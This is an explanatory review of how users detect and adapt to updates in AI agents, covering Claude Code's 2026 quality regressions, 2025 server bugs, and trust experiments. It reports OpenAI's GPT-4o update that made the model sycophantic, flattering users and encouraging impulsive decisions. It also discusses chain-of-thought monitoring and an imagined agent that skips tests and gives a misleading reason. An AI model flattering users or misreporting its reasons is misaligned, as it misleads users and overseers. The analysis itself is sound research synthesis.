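- 4 March: Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium.
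- Early March: Anthropic starts to investigate reports of worse results.
- 26 March: An update is supposed to discard old reasoning once, when a user returns to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it goes on discarding reasoning at every later turn.
- 7 April: Anthropic restores the higher default effort.
- 10 April: Anthropic fixes the bug.
- 16 April: Alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic adds an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needs more.
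- 20 April: Anthropic removes the instruction.
- 23 April: Anthropic resets all subscribers' usage limits by way of amends.

Internal tests failed for a different reason each time. They did detect that lower effort reduced quality, but they measured the loss as slight and the waits as much shorter. Anthropic judged this tradeoff worthwhile and later called it the wrong one.

The bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and short tests never sit idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. After an affected session resumed, the agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget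 things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

Several weeks of tests showed no sign that the length limit did harm. Anthropic then ran a wider set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one of them showed a drop of 3%. Differences of that size are hard to detect. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a tester needs about 2,900 jobs on each version, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At a dozen jobs a day, that would take about eight months for each version.

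User reports were a poor guide at first because, as Anthropic explains, each change affected different users on a different schedule. A user who had set the effort to high by hand would have had no trouble until 16 April, unless they left a session idle, for example over a lunch break, and met the bug when they resumed it. The bug was still active when Anthropic restored the default effort on 7 April, so some users saw an improvement while others kept complaining. In early March, Anthropic also could not tell the new complaints from the usual weekly variation.

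Anthropic clearly explained only one of the three changes to users at the time, the lower effort setting, and users could reverse it themselves. Anthropic announced it in a message inside the product. After complaints, it added notices at startup and a visible control for the setting, but most users kept medium effort.

Most users did not undo the change, even though they were told about it and given a way to do so. Anthropic doesn't explain why. Some users may have preferred faster answers and slower use of their allowance. Others may have assumed, as is usually sensible, that the vendor had chosen the default well. A developer who saw the notice about effort would also still have to work out that effort was the reason her agent missed something, much as a pilot has to get from a shaking control column to the right procedure.

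One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from reading code first towards editing it first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but that the symptoms match. Her method supports the idea that a record of an agent's actions can reveal a change sooner than a count of its mistakes, though few users have that many sessions or the time to study them.

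Pinning the model would not have protected Claude Code users, because the harness around it changed. Companies that called the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

### Two incidents in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the servers that ran its models in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of requests at its peak. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message affected. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users had a consistently worse agent while their colleagues noticed nothing. Pinning the model version would not have helped, because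 the requests already named the right model.

The other two bugs affected how the models chose each piece of text. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. With the other, the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reports that its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also restricted which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug began, the company told users on its status page that it had found the root causes (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025).

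OpenAI's incident in April 2025 was much shorter. An update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' concerns.

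| Change | Began | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |
| Claude: requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (full rollout later) | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
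| Claude: faulty text selection (Haiku 3.5) | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | about 29 April | 5 |

The sycophantic update reached all of ChatGPT within two days, and people could recognise the fault in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI reduced the problem with new instructions after three days, then withdrew the update. The two slowest corrections were for changes that were slight or affected few people at first. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which small changes took far longer to detect than large ones.

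The durations also apply to the companies, which had staff investigating and data from a great many users, so they don't show how soon any individual noticed. Like aviation accident reports, they cover only the cases that came to light.

### Gradual release and change notes

Both companies promised to test more. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and have more of its staff use the same version as customers. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and made it possible to block a release because of the model's behaviour, even when other metrics look good. These measures should catch repeats of known faults, but they are less certain to catch new ones, since each of these incidents involved something the existing tests did not cover.

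In a gradual release, a company tries to limit the damage from faults that tests miss by giving a change to a small group first and watching for trouble before extending it to everyone. Anthropic promised gradual releases and a waiting period for changes that might reduce quality, but it was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025. OpenAI also ran a trial, and the trial group preferred the sycophantic version. A trial can detect only what the company measures, and people's immediate approval is a poor measure of flattery. A trial also needs enough users, because one with a few hundred jobs could easily miss a three-point fall.

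During a gradual release, two developers in the same office may be supervising different versions of an agent without knowing it. If one reports that the agent has stopped running the full test suite and the other sees it run as usual, they may attribute the difference to chance. If the agent displayed its current model and harness versions, they could check whether they were using the same ones.

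Change notes could supply that label. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI did not know about the sycophancy at release, so a note listing every known limitation would still have left it out. But a note with only the date and the part that changed would have given anyone who found the model oddly flattering that weekend a reason to suspect the update.

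## Experiments in which an AI adviser changes partway through

Experiments can show what individual users do when a system changes, which incident reports don't. Researchers have mostly run these experiments with AI advisers, which suggest an answer and leave the decision to a person. An adviser is simpler than an agent because it takes no actions of its own, but an update to either can make users' knowledge of it out of date.

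### Noticing that the model is different

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath*, had 252 people search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight searches, a face-recognition model returned a ranked list of candidates, and the participant decided which showed the same face as the portrait. The software chose at random between a Microsoft model from 2017 and its successor from 2021. After every search but the first, the participant said whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

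With the same settings, the older model returned 378 candidates on average and the newer one 20. In the researchers' own test, the newer model found 76% of the true matches and the older one 54%. Even so, people correctly judged whether the model had changed in only 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, which is no better than guessing. They were right 57% of the time when it had changed and 38% when it had not.

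In the study by Mohanty and colleagues, people said "different" in 57% of the comparisons with a change and 62% of those without one, so their answers were almost unrelated to whether the model had changed. The researchers conclude that people were better at identifying a change than at recognising that nothing had changed, but a simpler explanation is that people said "different" about three times in five either way.

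Most searches used a new portrait, which probably made it hard to see how the model affected the results, because a blurred face can make a good model look bad. People also relied on how accurate each model had seemed, which was poor evidence. The number of candidates had no detectable effect on their answers, although the comparison screen showed both counts. Anyone who treated a jump from 20 candidates to several hundred as a change would probably have done much better.

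People behaved differently with the newer model even though they couldn't say when the model had changed. They scrolled through about 12 fewer candidates and spent 17 seconds less on each search, presumably mostly because there was less to look at. They also rated the newer model as more accurate. They found 63% of the true matches on their lists, up from 56%, and were right about as often when they declared a match. Believing that the model had changed led them to scroll through two more candidates but otherwise made almost no difference to what they did.

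Participants in an earlier experiment did notice changes. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces, though the researchers had drawn them. For some people the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the rounds, for others it fell by the same steps, and for the rest it stayed at 80%. When asked afterwards how the system had changed, the three groups gave clearly different answers, with the rising-accuracy group reporting the most improvement and the falling-accuracy group the least.

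Changes in the adviser's accuracy were much easier to see in this task, because anyone can tell whether a box contains a face, whereas matching two old portraits is hard even for enthusiasts. Each level of accuracy also lasted for 30 photographs, and the researchers asked participants to estimate it after every round.

People noticed improvement more readily than decline. Participants whose system improved gave ratings 1.37 standard deviations higher than those whose system stayed the same, while participants whose system declined gave ratings only 0.50 lower. Half of the participants believed their corrections were training the system, which might have led them to expect improvement, but their ratings of the change did not differ detectably from the other half's.

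The change in accuracy had no detectable effect on trust. Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust only once, at the end, after every participant had seen 18 errors in 90 photographs. Participants may have judged the whole session, in which case their trust would match the system's average accuracy but not its current accuracy. The experiment could also have missed a real effect. With about 51 people for each pattern of accuracy, a simple comparison of two patterns has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.55 standard deviations.

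### When good chess advice turns bad

A 2022 chess experiment by Chong and colleagues comes closer to a sudden regression. Its 100 participants each worked through 30 problems, choosing a move, seeing an AI's suggestion and then making a final choice. For one group, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 problems and 20% in the last 10. Another group had the reverse order.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed the data. In the group whose advice got worse, 70% of final moves were good in the ten problems before the change, 21% in the five just after it and 33% in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice did not get detectably worse, so the problems had not simply become harder.

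The 21% score is close to what people would have got by accepting every suggestion. Their scores then rose by 12 percentage points within a few problems, so some of them were adjusting. The simple formula for the ideal delay implies that someone who kept a perfect tally and could tell good suggestions from bad would need only about eight suggestions to detect a drop that large.

Liu also reports that, of the 48 players who had done well enough before the change to be included, only four (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their earlier score in the last five problems. The earlier score included the benefit of good advice, whereas a player who rejected every bad suggestion after the change would have had only her own first moves to rely on. Full recovery may therefore have been impossible for many players, and the result combines the effects of misplaced reliance and of losing a good assistant.

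Becoming more sceptical of all advice would not solve the problem. Liu examined another experiment, in which 244 people made 24 judgements about art and received misleading advice on five of them. On those five, the advice reduced their accuracy from 51% to 34%. The people who were misled least tended to do worse on the other 19 judgements, where the advice was correct.

### After the fault has gone

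Some faults last only a short time, as several of Anthropic's server bugs did. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied what happens after such a fault ends. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement and then learned whether they were correct. Normally, high confidence went with right answers. For one group, the AI gave confident, wrong answers to questions 11 to 15 and then returned to normal.

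Average bets were 5 cents in that group and 7 cents in a group that never saw the fault. People also judged fewer answers correctly, 78% compared with 89%. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident wrong answers:

| Confident wrong answers | Average bet, questions 41–60 | Answers judged correctly, questions 41–60 | Earnings from question 19 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
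| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

By the last 20 questions, people in the five-wrong-answer group could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as people who had seen no fault. But they still bet 1.5 cents less on each judgement, so their willingness to rely on their judgement recovered more slowly than its accuracy. Lee and See's account of trust inertia predicts this kind of delay.

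Betting less cost people money because the fault did not return, but they could not have known it wouldn't. Somebody who has seen a system fail five times in a row, with great confidence, has good reason to be cautious. The developer would be in the same position if a vendor said it had fixed a bug and she could not check the fix herself.

Distrust also spread from one type of question to the other. When the fault affected only the mathematics questions or only the trivia questions, people bet less on both kinds, though the drop was about half as large for the unaffected kind. In Lee and See's terms, people's trust had some functional specificity, but not enough. If an agent damages a database, the developer might therefore also lose some trust in its interface repairs, even though they are as good as before.

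### Relearning what a signal means

An update can also change what an agent's signals mean, such as its report that "all tests pass". In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn the meaning of an unfamiliar signal. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and then learned whether it was. The AI was right half the time. Depending on the group, its confidence was well matched to its accuracy, too high, too low, or reversed, so that low confidence went with right answers.

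Participants began the experiment expecting high confidence to mean a right answer, so the reversed condition resembles an update that goes against what users have come to expect, even though the AI did not change partway through.

| What the AI's confidence was like | Judged correctly, first ten | Judged correctly, last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
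| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Within about ten minutes, people corrected for confidence that was too high or too low. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of people never learned the pattern by the researchers' standard, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model of how a person turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into a belief, v, that its answer is right:

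ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. After each answer, the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to how wrong their belief turned out to be. If the AI's confidence is always too high, people can correct for much of the error by lowering b. In that group, the average values imply that people at first gave an answer with 60% confidence about a 70% chance of being right, and by the end only about a 32% chance. With reversed confidence, w has to change from positive to negative, but many people's w only fell to zero, meaning they had stopped using the AI's confidence but had not learned that higher confidence now meant an answer was less likely to be right.

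If this carries over to agents, a supervisor should cope fairly well with an update that makes an agent express more or less confidence in all its work, but have more trouble with one that reverses the meaning of a cue. For example, an agent might write long summaries when it has struggled with a job, then after an update write them only for work it has checked thoroughly. The supervisor might keep closely reading the edits with long summaries, even though the others now need more attention.

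### Beliefs and what people do with them

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people change their minds about an AI, which is a separate step from relying on it differently. It uses data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions about grammar, travel plans and pictures. For each decision, people chose whether to use an AI's answer, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change after 67.3% of the decisions.

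A person can take new evidence into account and still leave their rating unchanged. If their belief rests on the equivalent of ten earlier answers, seven of them right, one more right answer should raise it only from 70% to 73%, and a person who rounds to the nearest 10% wouldn't move the slider. But rounding can't explain all the unchanged ratings. People who never moved the slider in 30 decisions were no closer to the AI's true accuracy at the end of a task than at the start. Their average error was about 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for everyone else. When people did change their ratings, the changes were about the right size according to statistical theory.

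In the original analysis, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were substantially more likely to hand it the decision. The link was weakest for the questions about pictures, perhaps because people handed most of those over anyway. Biswas and colleagues mention a possible failure in which people's beliefs change but their reliance does not. They do not show that this happened, and they did not plan any change in the AI's behaviour.

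The betting game gives better evidence of a gap between judgement and behaviour, because people's judgements recovered before their bets did. A training study that Liu reanalysed also suggests a gap. Among people who had assessed their own performance badly, a tutorial cut errors in self-assessment by about a third, but it did not detectably help them when the AI's advice was wrong. A supervisor may therefore answer questions about an updated agent correctly and still handle its work as she did before.

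### Updates that fit what people have learned

So far the burden of adjusting has fallen on the person. Developers can also try to build updates that disturb people's habits less. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a score for how well an update does this:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

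Suppose an old version of an agent gets 80 of 100 jobs right and a new version gets 90 right, including 72 of the original 80. The compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9. Of the new version's ten errors, two are on jobs the old version also got wrong and eight are on jobs the old version got right. Before the update, a developer who knew exactly which 20 jobs to check would catch every error. If she keeps checking the same 20 after the update, she will catch two errors and miss eight, even though the agent is more accurate.

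A score of 0.9 is close to the minimum here. Even if all ten of the new version's errors fell on jobs that the old one got right, the score would be 70/80, or 0.875. A score of 0.9 is also what we would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated, since the new version gets 90% of all jobs right. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside the new version's accuracy. By the same measure, the grading update in which GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of its predecessor's correct grades wrong would score only a little over 0.5.

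Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no money. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin made errors only within the old pattern, while for others it also made errors outside it.

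Compared with players who had no update, players did better if their update fitted the old pattern and worse if it broke the pattern. Those whose update broke the pattern did worse even though their version of Marvin was more accurate, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The payments show why the damage can be so large. A player who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 labels in every 100 and earns $3.20. If all 15 of the updated Marvin's errors fall within the old pattern, she can carry on as before and still earn $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 fall outside it, so she accepts 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents. These heavy penalties make an incompatible update look worse than it would if errors cost less, but a faulty refund can easily cost a shop more than four good repairs are worth.

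Ordinary training does little to prevent such updates. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every update improved the predictions overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A model trained on only 200 examples is crude, so these updates were probably more disruptive than most.

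Their remedy is to change what training rewards. A model normally learns by reducing its loss, L, a number that is larger the more wrong its predictions are. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

total loss = L + λ × D

D equals the ordinary loss on cases that the old version got right, and zero on all others. A mistake on a case the old version got right therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as any other mistake, or twice as much when λ = 1. Penalising every departure from the old version's predictions worked less well, partly because it taught the new version to copy old mistakes.

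The penalty lowers accuracy because preserving the old model's correct predictions makes it harder to fix its errors. In the three prediction tasks, developers could generally gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes a way to ease this trade-off by fitting the penalty to each user's cases, though the gains varied widely between users.

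Giving up some accuracy can be worthwhile. Suppose the penalty produced a version of the agent that gets only 88 jobs right, but keeps 79 of the 80 that the old version got right. Of its 12 errors, 11 fall where the developer already checks, so only one gets past her, compared with eight from the version that gets 90 right. A new customer, who has no habits from the old version, would be better off with the more accurate one, so a vendor with both kinds of customer can't choose one update that suits everybody.

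The score is harder to apply to language-model agents because it needs a right answer for every case, which many agent jobs lack. Chance also lowers the score, so an agent with a 90% chance of getting each job right would score only about 0.9 when compared with itself. The developer could still compute a rough score when she reruns her old jobs, but a list of the jobs that no longer work would be more useful to her.

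### Telling people and showing them

A vendor can also leave the update as it is and help people understand it, most simply by telling them that something has changed. Mohanty and colleagues followed ten experienced users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits, after it added the newer face-recognition model. The users knew that the model was new but received no details about it. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten portraits, with the option to switch between the old and new models, and kept a diary.

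They preferred the new model for 54 portraits and the old one for 27, and chose both for the other 19. Their explanations of the difference contradicted each other. One thought the new model concentrated on hairstyle, another on the eyes and the shape of the nose. One came to believe it read words written on the photographs. Two thought the old model was slower, although the two models took the same time to respond. These users could compare the versions because they knew the model had changed, but they did not gain an accurate picture of how the versions differed. Ten volunteers from one website can't show how common such mistakes are, but these people knew the task well and had every opportunity to examine the two versions.

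Telling people only that a model has been updated may even raise their trust when it shouldn't. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites work by Pareek and colleagues in which such a notice could help restore people's trust after failures. This is useful if the update fixed the problem, but people can't tell from the notice whether it did.

Solomon and colleagues tested whether showing people the change works better. Their 280 participants trained an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent, corrected its moves and received an updated version. The researchers told them in advance that the update might be better or worse. Three groups then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw both versions on the board where participants had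 just corrected the agent, another on a random board, and the third on the board where their scores differed most. A fourth group received only a text notice, and the new version replaced the old one automatically.

The choice of board mattered most when the update was harmful. People who saw the board with the greatest contrast chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The second group therefore kept the worse agent more often than not, even after watching both versions. When the update was an improvement, the two groups judged the agent's overall performance about equally well.

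The board that people had corrected was misleading because the software had picked the new version for matching their corrections there, so the new version was most likely to look good on that board. The developer could be misled in the same way. If she complains about time zones, receives an update and tries it on a job with time zones, she will probably see an improvement and may miss what has got worse elsewhere.

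People did not seem to know which demonstrations helped them. The groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and people who saw the corrected board were the most likely to say it showed how their feedback had changed the agent. A vendor that chooses update displays by asking customers which they like could therefore choose poor ones.

People in the experiment's notice group ended up with the worst agents on average, but they couldn't reject an update, so their result doesn't measure how well a person could judge one after reading a notice. The researchers also picked the contrasting board using a scoring rule that measured exactly how good each version was. A vendor of coding agents has no such rule for most jobs, but it could still show the developer jobs on which the two versions differ and let her decide which did better. She would need to see several, because one extreme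 case may not be typical.

### Short sessions and quick answers

All of these experiments except the diary study were short. The betting game took about 7 minutes on average, the confidence experiment about 9, the face-detection task 14 and the grid experiment 25. Participants had only minutes to form habits before an update disrupted those habits, whereas the developer in the diary study had a month. People's difficulty with reversed confidence suggests that habits from long experience are harder to change. If so, the short experiments make adjustment look easier than it is.

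Most of the advisers also did only one kind of task, and each answer was either right or wrong. An update to an agent, by contrast, can make it better at some kinds of work and worse at others. The experiments with Marvin and with two kinds of question come closest to this, but each involved only one pattern of errors at a time.

Quick feedback probably matters most. In the betting game, the confidence experiment and the game with Marvin, people learned immediately after every decision whether the AI was right. The developer may not learn this until a customer complains. If she gives an agent a dozen jobs a day and its faults take ten days to surface, she will accept about 120 jobs from the new version before she has any evidence about the first. Chess players began to recover within ten problems, but her recovery could take weeks.

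The researchers also drew participants' attention to change, which employers rarely do. Mohanty and colleagues asked after nearly every search whether the model was different, and Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants to estimate the system's accuracy after every round. None of these experiments measured how long people take to notice a change when nobody has asked them to look for one. Unlike a developer, however, the participants had no log of the adviser's steps and could not ask other users whether it had been behaving oddly for them too.

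## What people learn from a model's reasoning, explanations and stated confidence

Most of the advisers in those experiments gave people an answer and perhaps a percentage. A language-model agent can also describe its plan, give reasons for a step and answer questions about its work. If people understood these messages, they might keep track of a changing agent more easily than they did older automation, because the messages would reveal the change.

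### The case for an agent that explains itself

A written plan can help a supervisor project what the agent will do next, and a stated reason can help her understand what it has just done. If she doesn't know what "all tests" means, she can ask. Had the developer asked that on Monday, the answer could have revealed the narrower test run, provided the agent answered correctly. Displays showing how older automation worked reduced the harm from failures in most of the experiments Wickens counted, but designers had to decide in advance what those displays would contain, whereas a supervisor can ask an agent about whatever puzzles her.

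Overseers may learn even more from a model's visible reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that AI systems that "think" in human language give overseers a unique opportunity to look for intent to misbehave, although they call the method imperfect and possibly fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. But the monitor in that work is another AI model, and human readers may benefit less because they get bored and have deadlines.

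An explanation can fail because it doesn't reflect what drives the model, or because the reader misunderstands it. Suppose the agent skips the refund tests because of an instruction in the harness to save time. If it writes that the edit can't affect refunds, the developer won't learn the real reason however carefully she reads. It might instead write "running the local suite for speed", which is accurate, but she could take "local" to mean every test on her machine. Clearer wording or some training for the developer could correct the second problem, but not the first.

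### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

Users don't normally see a model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this with the confidence of people who read the model's explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

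The table shows how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 78% | 59% |

The difference matters when a supervisor has to choose which edits to check. Suppose errors are rare and she has time to check only the 20% of edits that seem most doubtful. If her levels of doubt about right and wrong edits follow two bell curves of equal width, she would catch about 30% of the errors with a score of 59% and about 60% with a score of 78%. Checking edits at random would catch 20%.

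Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, which may have been partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers selected questions across high and low levels of model confidence, so the set probably contained more hard questions than people usually ask. The models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

In a second experiment, 179 people read a model's answers, which were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People had less confidence in answers that sounded less sure and more confidence in answers with longer explanations. The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

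Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' confidence in these answers was closer to their actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the main fault lay in the ordinary explanations, which left out most of the model's uncertainty. Readers were, however, wrong to trust longer explanations more. If this effect carries over to agents, an update that makes an agent's summaries longer could raise a supervisor's trust without any improvement in the work. A limit on length, like the one Anthropic briefly gave Claude Code, could lower trust even if the work is no worse.

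Better judgement did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve people's answers, because most of them didn't know enough about the subject to find the right one. A developer can make better use of a warning, since she can run a test or read the code. But she may need more than knowledge to recognise when to be suspicious. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it.

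Many errors would be hard to find even if an agent reported its internal confidence exactly, because confidence, like trust, can be right on average without showing which jobs to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites one method of estimating confidence that scored 79% on average across 30 combinations of model and task, close to the best figure in the table. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model with a well-calibrated confidence signal has to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

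The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are old, and newer ones may express doubt more accurately. The study also used short questions with one right answer each. An agent's report on three hours of work may contain dozens of claims, and a single "I am fairly confident" at the end doesn't show which of them the agent is unsure about.

### From one good answer to the next job

People also draw conclusions from the answers themselves. After an agent fixes a difficult time-zone bug, the developer may assume it can handle simpler work with dates. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this kind of inference. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with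 questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change it. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimate. It predicted that people revise their expectations 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. If that holds at work, people should notice a change in an agent sooner from a visible mistake than from a run of successes.

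Some of the inferences were reasonable, because they would usually hold for a person, but wrong about the model. People who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got a sum wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle and failed on an almost identical one.

Vafa and colleagues show how this can make a better model worse in use. For example, one model can do only arithmetic, while its successor can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user of the first model asks it only arithmetic questions and always gets right answers. A user of the second sees it solve hard problems, assumes it can do all mathematics, and asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, so a third of the answers are wrong. This update is perfect by the compatibility measure of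 Bansal and colleagues, since the new model gets everything right that the old one did, but the user gets more wrong answers because she extends her trust to new kinds of question.

The evidence that real models have this effect is weaker. To compare eight models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They averaged this over 500 pairs of questions and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. When α was 1, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When α was 99, which represents someone who uses a model only if she is 99% sure it will answer correctly, GPT-4 had the lowest score. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

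However, the scores at α = 99 ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, a difference small enough to be due to chance in a sample of that size. With so much weight on wrong answers, the rescaled score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so getting fewer questions wrong hardly improves GPT-4's score. The scores imply that people would expect a right answer a little over 60% of the time on the questions each of the eight models failed. People's expectations are therefore a poor guide to when a model will fail, but the scores don't show that GPT-4 would do more harm than a weaker model.

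### Following the steps of a reasoning text

Visible reasoning gives readers more useful information than a bare answer if they can tell which parts of it matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this, using simple school mathematics problems that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, always solved. They removed one sentence from a model's reasoning, kept the rest and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one.

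Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. In each question, they chose which of four marked sentences a later sentence depended on. The average score was 29%, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. People who took longer, had a technical background or were familiar with reasoning texts scored no higher. At least half the participants agreed on an answer to 25 of the questions, but the popular answer was right only 40% of the time. With so few questions, that 40% could still be due to chance.

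People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. A supervisor who had learned to read one model's reasoning might therefore do worse after an update to another model. However, the study used only about 25 questions per model, and a different selection might have narrowed the gap.

In one of the test's problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the reader must pick the earlier sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model went on to discuss what it should find first. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the original problem.

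This is a strict test of whether people can predict a model's next sentence, which a supervisor rarely needs to do. She needs to know whether a mistaken assumption led to an action, such as deleting a database table, and a reader who fails the test could still spot such an assumption. A low score could also mean either that people misread the text or that the text was misleading, because even someone who reasoned perfectly would be wrong if the model used its sentences in ways that their meaning doesn't suggest. The result is still a reason for caution when a reader infers that the agent noticed one thing and therefore did another.

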